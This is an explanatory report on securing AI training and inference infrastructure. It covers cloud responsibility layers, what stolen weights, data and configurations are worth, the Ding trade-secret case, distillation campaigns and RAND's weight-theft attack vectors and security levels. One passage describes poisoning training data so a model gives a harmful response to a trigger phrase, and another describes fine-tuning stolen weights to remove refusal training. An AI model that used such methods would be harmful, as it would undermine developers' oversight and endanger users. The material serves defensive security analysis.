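# Security of AI infrastructure: valuable model weights, scarce compute and the weakest component

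## How AI models are trained and run on cloud machines

Security of AI infrastructure is the protection of the computers, networks, storage and software on which developers train AI models and run them for users. AI developers rent much of this equipment from cloud companies, often from several at once, so their most valuable files tend to be stored in data centers that other companies own and maintain.

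A modern AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model. That hardware is mostly GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. The processing power they supply is called "compute".

### One model from storage to users

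Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights from the South Korean company Upstage, is a useful example because one of the suppliers, Lablup, published unusually full records of its training. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers with eight GPUs each, or 504 GPUs in total. Sixty servers did the training and three were spares. Five organisations operated the cluster together: SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage built the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. They pooled their measurements in one monitoring system. Sharing measurements does not mean sharing access to the weights, but the training run depended on equipment or software from all five.

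Training starts with data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss project trained Apertus, a 70-billion-weight model, on a public supercomputer. The team downloaded most of its text from established archives and converted it into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The tokens filled about 63 terabytes in roughly 2,800 files. The team first kept these files on ordinary shared disks, but thousands of processes reading at once made the training speed erratic, so it moved them to faster solid-state storage. The team also kept a training recipe consisting of the model's architecture, the plan for splitting work across GPUs, and launch scripts with the batch sizes and learning rates.

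When a training session starts, the servers copy the data they need from shared storage. Each Solar Open server loaded about 200 gigabytes of training data and previously saved model state into its own memory over about 25 minutes, after which storage traffic fell to almost nothing. Each GPU then works through its share of the text, predicts the next token at every point, and calculates how the weights should change to improve the predictions. The GPUs combine these corrections over a fast network and repeat the process for weeks. Solar Open's cluster had separate physical networks for this traffic, for storage and for management.

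Hardware fails often at this scale. Lablup recorded 23 abnormal terminations in 24 runs, about one for every 56 hours of training. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. Solar Open's cluster wrote one about every 2 hours 13 minutes for most of the campaign, and Lablup detected 523 in 55 days. Each was about 1.3 terabytes, several times the size of the weights alone. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing methods, explains that the working copy of the weights takes 2 bytes per weight, while a common training method also needs a more precise copy and two sets of running averages, which take another 12 bytes per weight. For 102 billion weights, that gives about 204 gigabytes for the model and 1.4 terabytes for a full checkpoint, close to what Lablup measured.

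A checkpoint is copied from GPU memory to the server's main memory, and from there to shared storage. Training software commonly splits it into hundreds or thousands of files, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). Storage use on the Solar Open cluster rose from about 450 to 963 terabytes in those 55 days, and Lablup names checkpoints as the main cause. Keeping all 523 checkpoints would have taken more space than that increase, so the team presumably deleted some. The increase is still large enough for almost four hundred complete copies, and the later checkpoints are close to the finished model.

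A newly trained model mostly continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions or suits a particular job. The fine-tuning configuration is the data selection, the settings and any added weights that adapt the model to its purpose. For Apertus, volunteers labelled a sample of the instruction data, and the team used those labels to compare several automatic classifiers and chose the best one to label the rest. The volunteers used a web application running on the infrastructure that held the datasets. A further stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own scored answers, and Coles and colleagues note that it requires several instances of the model running at once. Each stage brings more software and more people into contact with the data or the weights.

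Finally, the developer copies the weights to servers that run the model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in GPU memory, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while inference spreads over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. The weights also stay the same across millions of requests. Inference needs far less hardware per copy of the model than training does. Solar Open's 204 gigabytes of weights took sixty servers to train but would fit on one of them, since its eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total.

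The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings as operations that require direct access to the model's weights. The standard is a draft for the highest level of RAND's five-level scale, which rates developers by how capable an attacker they can withstand.

### The layers of a cloud

Engineers describe a cloud as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the building, with its power, cooling and guards. The building houses servers, GPUs and network cards, which contain firmware. This low-level software is built into the component, starts before the operating system and runs beneath it. Cables and switches join the servers into a network.

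The provider has to divide its machines among customers. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. One physical server can run several for different customers, with a program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. A container is lighter and packs a program together with the libraries it needs, but it is less isolated because it shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the machine. Some clouds skip the virtual machine and rent out bare metal, a whole physical server with no provider software layer between the customer and the hardware. No other customer uses the server at the same time, but the previous customer is still a security concern. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, notes that virtual machines are quicker to hand over because the underlying operating system can stay in place between customers, while on bare metal it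 has to change. The controls that stop one customer from reaching another's machines or data are called tenant isolation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, moves part of this work on its bare-metal servers to separate processors on the network cards.

The control plane is the software that creates, schedules and manages machines and workloads. Whoever controls it decides which programs run where. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the services that run alongside it. Storage services hold the training datasets, model weights and outputs. Identity and access services control which people and programs can use which resources. Logging services collect the records that investigators need after an incident. Model-serving software runs on top of these services. It loads the weights onto GPUs and adjusts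 capacity to demand, and users reach it through web and programming interfaces.

Each layer combines components from different makers. Coles and colleagues list eight pieces of software and hardware between the Apertus code and the disks, including NVIDIA's GPU libraries, a network plug-in from Amazon's cloud division and an interconnect from HPE.

### Who secures which layer

Cloud companies publish a "shared responsibility model", which sets out the layers the provider looks after and those it leaves to the customer. This division differs for each kind of provider.

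Hyperscale clouds are the very large general providers, such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS secures everything from the building up to the host operating system and virtualisation layer. A customer who rents a virtual machine is responsible for its operating system, applications and firewall settings. With managed storage, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, so the customer is responsible only for its data, encryption choices and access permissions. Mistakes in these can still expose model weights.

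Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", mainly rent out AI chips. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* attributes their rise to a shortage of computing capacity, because hyperscale clouds had secured most of the advanced chips and start-ups and laboratories could not get capacity fast enough. McKinsey counts more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, with ten to 15 at meaningful scale in the United States, and notes that a newcomer can set up a cluster without building the full range of software that a hyperscale cloud has. Some of these firms have still become central. By its own count, in *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, CoreWeave has nine of the ten leading model providers as customers.

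CoreWeave is responsible for the building, hardware, network, control plane, operating system images and drivers, while the customer is responsible for its containers, its workloads and the data in its storage. Neither this list nor the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Crusoe, another specialist cloud, lists firmware separately, so customers have to infer that the provider is responsible for it as part of the hardware.

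Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for software updates. Crusoe supplies patched operating system images, but a customer's existing machines keep running the old image until the customer replaces them. CoreWeave's customers likewise have to queue a reboot before an update reaches machines already in use. A reboot is unwelcome during a training run because it interrupts the work. Solar Open's longest session ran for 9.3 days, and a restart typically took half an hour of loading before the GPUs resumed training. A known flaw can therefore remain unpatched for days even when both companies keep to the agreement.

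In colocation, several firms place their own servers in one building. CoreSite's *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT* says that the data centre company secures the facility, while the customer secures its racks, its servers and everything on them. Equinix, another colocation company, takes responsibility for securing more layers as customers buy additional services. British government guidance from NPSA (2022) says that customers must control who can reach their networking equipment, however secure the building is.

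A developer with its own data centre must secure every layer, but it can also repair most of them itself. At the Swiss supercomputing centre, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept crashing servers during the Apertus runs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for the machine still had the flaw. The centre's engineers worked around it by modifying NVIDIA's driver, whereas a cloud tenant would have had to file a support ticket.

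The table below compares the four arrangements for an AI developer that rents virtual machines from a hyperscale cloud or bare-metal servers from a specialist cloud.

| Layer | Hyperscale cloud | Specialist GPU cloud | Colocation | Own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Servers, GPUs, firmware | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
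| Network | Provider; developer sets firewall rules | Provider; developer sets rules inside its cluster | Developer, beyond the building's connections | Developer |
| Operating system | Provider for the host, developer inside the virtual machine | Provider builds it, developer decides when to update | Developer | Developer |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Storage | Provider runs it, developer manages the contents | Provider runs it, developer manages the contents | Developer | Developer |
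| Identity and access | Provider supplies the tools, developer grants the permissions | Provider supplies the tools, developer grants the permissions | Developer | Developer |
| Logging | Provider for the infrastructure, developer for its own machines | Provider for the hardware, developer for its applications | Developer | Developer |
| Containers and model-serving software | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

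In practice the columns overlap. CoreWeave places servers with colocation companies, which it requires to follow two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It also lists Google, another hyperscale cloud, among its customers. So a developer may have a contract with one company while a second runs the servers and a third secures the building. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for its cloud partners also divides the customer's side into the tenant, who builds an application, and the end user, who is responsible for the security of the application in use and of the data in it.

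### The Atlantic Council's three claims

Brackett's March 2026 brief is mostly about how cloud companies disclose flaws, but in two sentences she makes three claims about AI infrastructure as a target.

AI developers have concentrated highly valuable property in cloud environments: model weights, private training data, unpublished research methods and fine-tuning configurations. Solar Open's storage system, for example, holds hundreds of checkpoints. Inference is less concentrated because the weights leave the training cluster and spread across many sites, which gives a thief more places to look for them.

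She next claims that these assets are "only as secure as the weakest component of their infrastructure". If that is right, a developer that rents cloud machines cannot determine its level of security on its own, because other companies run many of the components.

Brackett's last claim is that the shortage of AI compute "may lead organizations to deprioritize security requirements" to get processing power quickly. She hedges this claim and offers no data and no example of a company that did this. She states her other two claims flatly, also without figures. McKinsey's history of the neoclouds makes the last claim plausible, since scarcity did send customers to newer providers, which Brackett says "may lack" the mature security operations of the hyperscale clouds. But a customer can move to a new provider without lowering its security requirements, and McKinsey's account does not cover what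 those customers asked about security before they signed.

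## What weights, training data and fine-tuning configurations are worth to a thief

Brackett's first claim is that an AI developer's files are valuable and sit close together in the cloud. Each file's value to a thief depends on what the thief can do with it. Stolen weights are ready to run, but a thief who copies a description of the training method still has to train a model.

### Model weights

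A weights file holds the result of all the computing that went into training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of training runs on the scale of today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the cost will exceed $1 billion by 2027.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs, and cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so nobody has to steal them. But when a developer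 keeps its weights secret, a thief who takes them avoids the cost of years of failed experiments as well as the cost of the final run.

Running a stolen copy costs far less than training the model. Assuming each GPU rents for $4 an hour, the single eight-GPU server that Solar Open needs costs about $280,000 for a year of continuous use. A leading model is probably larger and might need several servers, but even ten would cost about $2.8 million a year. The rental price would have to be more than thirty times higher for a year of running the model to cost as much as training it.

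Like the developer, a thief who wanted to serve a popular chatbot to millions of users would need far more chips than ten servers hold. Stealing the weights therefore saves the cost of training the model but not the cost of serving it. This matters particularly for China, where export controls have left developers with what CNAS calls a large and growing deficit in computing power. Stolen weights would help most with work that needs few copies of the model, such as research, hacking or writing training data for another model.

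A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because developers control the use of a model largely through the service around it. CNAS lists identity checks for new accounts, monitoring for suspicious patterns, classifiers that screen prompts, and checks of past logs for abuse. All of these run on computers that belong to the developer or its cloud partners, so they don't cover a copy running on the thief's own hardware.

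Stolen weights retain one safeguard, the model's training to refuse certain requests, because that training changes the weights themselves. But a thief can fine-tune the model to undo it, at very little cost compared with the original training. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy or update it.

A stolen copy of the model does not include the developer's later improvements. It also lacks the search tools, instructions and serving software that the developer built around the model, so it may perform worse than the commercial product until the thief builds replacements.

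### Training data

Much training data is hardly worth stealing because it is already public. A rival could download most of the text used to train Apertus, a Swiss language model, from the same archives its developers used. Licensed collections, answers written by specialists, records of users' conversations, and the work of filtering and cleaning the public text are more valuable because a rival cannot get them from those archives.

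Specialist answers are expensive because people have to write them. If a developer wants 100,000 worked solutions to hard problems in law or engineering, and each takes a specialist one hour at $50, the wages come to $5 million before anyone checks the answers. US companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize sell such data and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning. CNAS argues that China's equivalent industry is relatively undeveloped, and that Chinese developers may use the answers of US models as a substitute. If that is right, a stolen collection would be worth most to developers who have nowhere to buy one.

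Personal data has different buyers, such as criminals and intelligence services, who may have no interest in AI. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their legal troubles, and a developer that trains on these conversations stores them. CNAS raises a related worry that prompts sent through resellers of access to US models could be collected for intelligence, because some resellers route traffic over Chinese state-linked telecoms networks. The harm falls on users rather than the developer, and it outlasts the commercial value of a model, since a medical history does not go out of date when a better model appears.

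An intruder who can change files as well as read them could also tamper with the training data. They could add examples that teach the model a false fact, or a harmful response to one particular phrase, and the model might behave normally until somebody used that phrase. At 63 terabytes of tokens, the data is too large to read through, so the developer is unlikely to spot the change by looking. The developer can record a digital fingerprint of each file and check it before training starts, which reveals any later change but not bad examples that were already in the file. Once the model has learned from bad examples, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again.

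### Fine-tuning configurations

A fine-tuning configuration is small compared with the weights or the training data, but a rival who reads it can skip many of the experiments that produced it, such as those that settled the mix of examples and how to score the model's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied after the main training can improve a model greatly at low cost, and that a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is already public. For a thief without hundreds of millions of dollars, the configuration may therefore be more useful than a description of the main training run.

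Some fine-tuning configurations include added weights, which work only with the model they were made for. A thief can run the customised version immediately if that model is public, but the added weights are of little use if the model is secret and the thief doesn't have it.

Fine-tuning configurations also reveal information about customers. A bank that adapts a model to its own work supplies examples of its documents, its procedures and the mistakes it wants the model to stop making. A thief who copies the configuration learns what the bank uses the model for and where the model performs badly. The developer's own safety training carries a similar risk, because a thief can use a list of requests the model should refuse to find requests the developer did not think of.

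This information can be exposed through a supplier even when the developer's own systems have not failed. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. The files showed how large developers wanted to correct their models, and included instructions for improving Google's chatbot that Google had marked confidential. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

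### Research methods

Brackett's list of assets also includes unpublished research methods, which the RAND study calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cover every stage of a model's life, including architecture, data cleaning, fine-tuning and ways to make the finished model run faster.

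From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. If that average holds for both developers, one whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third of the computing its rival needs for the same result.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen method is in some respects worth more than the weights of any single model, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is the technique of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before publication could have made each of its own models much more usable. To apply a stolen method, a thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who lacks these can only sell the method to someone who has them.

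Methods are also harder to protect than weights, and some are so compact that a researcher could give them away in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, or ways an insight could leak, in nine categories. They set out five insight security levels that parallel RAND's five for weights, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help.

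The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and machines hold a complete method. This slows research by limiting how much researchers can discuss each other's results.

The framework is based on expert judgment. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists, ten in person and ten remote, rated each vector as feasible or not. They considered threats that work through people, such as recruited insiders and careless talk, highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. These ratings are a reason to take such threats seriously, but they do not show how often the threats occur. The study also does not estimate what any stolen method is worth.

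### One intrusion, several assets

Weights, training data and configurations often share storage because a training run needs all three. On the Solar Open cluster, for example, training data and checkpoints were stored together. An account that can start a run therefore needs read access to all three. Engineers who investigate failed runs also have good reason to hold that access, because they will want the checkpoints, settings and logs. A thief who steals such an engineer's credentials gets the same access.

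Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. They therefore treat securing the weights as a precondition for protecting the methods, which also requires further measures.

Brackett includes research methods among the property that developers have concentrated in the cloud, but the same RAND study finds that methods are hard to concentrate. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. A thief therefore has more places to look for it, and a developer could lose it even if its cloud storage were perfectly secure. Brackett's claim fits weights, datasets and configurations much better than it fits methods.

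How much an intruder can steal at once depends on how the developer has divided its systems. Shared storage makes a broad theft possible. The developer can limit the theft by keeping finished weights in a separate store, giving the fine-tuning team no access to the main training data, and issuing credentials that expire after each job.

### The documents taken from Google

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, gives the clearest public account of a theft from a leading AI developer. He took technical documentation for the machines that train models, and the charges did not concern model weights.

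Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the technology behind its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

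By then Ding had founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents, which referred to experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He left the trade-secret convictions in place, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than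 $189,000 in restitution.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up programme which the department accused of giving Zhisuan seed capital. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

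Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they relied on the judge's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. This fits the RAND researchers' point that a stolen method is worth little to someone who cannot act on it. But a company with chips, money and an experienced team might have got much more out of the documents, so the finding doesn't show that they were worthless.

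### Leaked weights and suspected theft

Weights have also leaked. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both developers had chosen to share the files with outsiders, so neither leak was a break-in. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and Meta soon let anyone download LLaMA's successor.

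These leaks show that weights can spread once they are outside the developer's systems, but they do not prove that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, from a developer that was trying to keep them secret.

Political language can hide the difference between copying a model's weights and extracting its capabilities. The passage that CNAS quotes from the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026, is about acquiring a model's capabilities through "model extraction attacks", although the bill's title suggests stolen weights. CNAS discusses the bill as a measure against people who query a model in large volumes and train another one on the answers. An accusation of this kind is not evidence that anyone has copied a weights file. The public record cannot rule out such a theft either, because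 a developer may not notice it or may not disclose it.

### Copying a model through its public interface

Training one model on another model's answers is called distillation. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, and needs no access to the weights. This raises an objection to the claim that weights attract thieves, because a rival that can train on a model's answers may have little reason to break into a data centre.

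NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The three US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

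Some dates in the advisory do not fit together as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later revisions of R1 and V3.

The US developer Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that this amounts to 150 to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $2 million to $6 million, which is little compared with the cost of a training run. The agencies say that the companies reduced their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

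The volume is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of fine-tuning where a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS argues that Anthropic's total, even when split among three companies, exceeds this by "orders of magnitude", but an equal split gives each company about 8 to 21 times as much.

How much the answers improve the new model is much less certain. To measure this directly, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has the materials. CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. Statements by Chinese researchers suggest that the practice is widespread, and Epoch AI found that distillation improved public models on specific benchmarks. CNAS also argues that well-run companies would not put so much effort into something that did not help. That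 is reasonable, but companies sometimes copy each other's mistakes, and the argument does not show how large the benefit is.

Distillation also takes more work than theft, because the copier needs a base model and enough computing to train it on the answers. The result is a different model with some of the original's skills. The step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer is especially useful for training. Many US developers hide it, but copiers have found ways to extract some of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, so that the copiers get poorer data.

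A thief who holds the weights can run the model without usage limits, read its reasoning in full and use the output to train other models. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or degrade the answers.

Stealing a model's weights is less worthwhile when anyone can use the model. A company that wants a good coding assistant can probably get much of what it needs by querying it, with less legal and practical risk than a break-in. Theft offers much more when outsiders cannot query the model, or when the thief wants abilities that the public version refuses to use.

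### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reduce the value of stolen weights. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. If the lag is still that short, a thief who takes the weights of a newly released model gains about three months over someone who waits for a free model of similar ability. A commercial rival might well decide that this head start isn't worth a difficult and illegal operation.

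An average lag can mislead because the lag varies from test to test. Chinese models, several of which are open-weight, come closer to US models on tests of software engineering than on tests of abstract reasoning, according to CNAS. A free model may write code as well as the leading model of a few months ago but still be far behind it in the ability a particular thief wants.

The lag is also measured from a model's release, but developers finish and test models before releasing them, and may keep some for internal use. A thief who takes a late checkpoint before release gains extra weeks or months, and gets a model that nobody outside the developer can distil.

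A stolen model with dangerous capabilities can be valuable to a thief even if free models soon match it. CNAS worries that Chinese hacking groups will gain the cyber abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A group that used a stolen model to break into a power company would need it to be better than the company's defences for only a few weeks, and the group could do the damage before a free model of equal ability came out three months later.

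The short lag may also depend partly on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot, which publishes open-weight models, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. If US developers become better at detecting and blocking distillation, open-weight models could fall further behind. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, and rivals who had relied on distillation would have more reason to steal them.

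## How model weights can be stolen and how well leading developers guard them

A company can use some secrets without exposing them. A bank's signing key, for example, is short enough to keep inside a hardware security module, a small tamper-resistant device. The bank sends in a document, the device returns a signature, and the key never leaves. Model weights are far too large for such a device, and the GPUs need them again for every word the model writes, so they have to stay in the memory of servers that also handle requests from the internet. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommended developing a similar device for AI models.

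Encrypting the weights on disk and in transit between data centres prevents a thief who copies the file from reading it without the key, but it doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Ordinary GPUs calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the weights first, and anyone who controls the server at that point can read them.

More copies of a model's weights give attackers more places to steal them from. A developer that runs 1,000 copies of a model for its users has 1,000 unencrypted sets of weights to protect, along with the stored file, its backups and the checkpoints. RAND lists five settings where a developer must guard a model: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. Different people and programs have access to the weights in each setting.

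Weights are easier to guard than research methods because nobody can memorise them. Solar Open's, for example, take up 204 gigabytes. Most people who work with a model don't need to copy its weights, so the developer can let them run experiments through software that returns the results but not the weights.

The size of model weights also makes an egress limit useful, because slowing the theft gives the security team more time to notice it. If a developer caps the data leaving a group of servers at 10 megabits per second, a copy of Solar Open's weights takes about 45 hours to get out, and weights ten times larger take about 19 days.

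Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right for different parts of a system. A server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 1,000 users sends out only about 1.6 megabits of text per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would not affect it. A service with a million simultaneous users sends out a thousand times as much, and a cap loose enough for that traffic would let a thief copy out the larger model in under three hours. A cap therefore works best close to the weights, on small groups of servers, and much less well at the outer edge of a busy data centre.

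### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

For the 2024 study, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. A vector only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights, so a real theft would probably combine several.

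| Category | Vectors | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | A server still runs a program with a known flaw after the maker has published a fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An employee gives a password to someone who poses as a colleague |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The software that checks identities has a flaw of its own |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A forgotten second copy of the weights has weaker protection than the first |
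| AI-specific attacks | 5 | The machine-learning software on a server contains a flaw |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Equipment gives off signals that reveal the data it is processing |
| Physical access | 7 | An intruder gets past the guards and reaches a server |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier fails to protect confidential information it holds |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A spy bribes an employee |

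The AI-specific category includes distillation, even though distillation doesn't take the weights file itself. Security teams at banks or arms manufacturers would recognize the other categories.

Attackers can get in through a flaw far from the asset they want. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. Security expertise does not remove the risk. Attackers have put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

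### Physical access

RAND's seven physical attack vectors range from leaving a portable device near a server to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Physical access matters because most of a cloud's protections are software, which relies on intact hardware.

Small lapses in physical security are serious because attack equipment can be compact. According to RAND, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A guard checking visitors' identity cards would not notice such a cable, so the stricter security levels in RAND's study add searches for unauthorised devices, and still stricter ones ban bringing any device near the machines that hold the weights.

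Colocation makes these measures harder, because technicians from several firms have good reason to be in the building. A developer can lock its own cage and watch its racks, but it cannot search another customer's equipment or choose whom that customer sends. A developer that wanted to ban devices or supervise every visitor would probably need a separate room, and perhaps a whole building.

A developer that rents servers has a related problem with repairs, because the cloud provider's staff do them. The developer did not hire these people and may not know their names, yet hardware in large clusters fails so often that they may replace parts every day.

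### Insiders

The five ways to steal weights through people are bribery, extortion, getting a candidate hired, pressuring the organisation itself, and using access that the organisation has approved. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came through approved access.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

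This dispute depends partly on what "access" means. Suppose 500 researchers can run experiments through an interface that returns only test results, and 20 engineers can copy the file containing the weights. A bribed researcher could misuse the model but could not easily steal it, and the developer can concentrate its strictest vetting and monitoring on the 20 engineers. The same restrictions help against outsiders who take over an employee's account or laptop, because they get only the access that employee had.

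Anthropic described controls of this kind in October 2024, in a plan still listed on its safety policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan would replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access. To get access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to add fake weights, so that opening them would reveal an intrusion. It called the plan non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

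Requiring a colleague's approval means that a thief has to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one. This control is weaker if colleagues approve requests out of habit.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND's researchers sort attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and define each security level (SL) by the class it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 most professional hackers who pick easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND says a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks, which is more cautious than its wording for the first four levels, where a system "can likely" stop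 the attacker.

For each level, the researchers describe a benchmark, which is the minimum set of measures they estimate the level requires. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions from SL3 up.

| Area | SL3 adds | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Central store on dedicated devices | Isolated store, with limits on output speed built into the hardware | Completely isolated network |
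| Use of weights | Software interfaces that make copying harder | Confidential computing; special hardware for outside connections | Strict limits on any connection to the isolated network |
| Building | Constant guards or locks; sweeps for intruders and devices | More guards; records of all access; no devices nearby | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Staff | Insider threat programme; approval by more than one person | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
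| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Source-code audits of hardware; stricter proof of where software came from | Products made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

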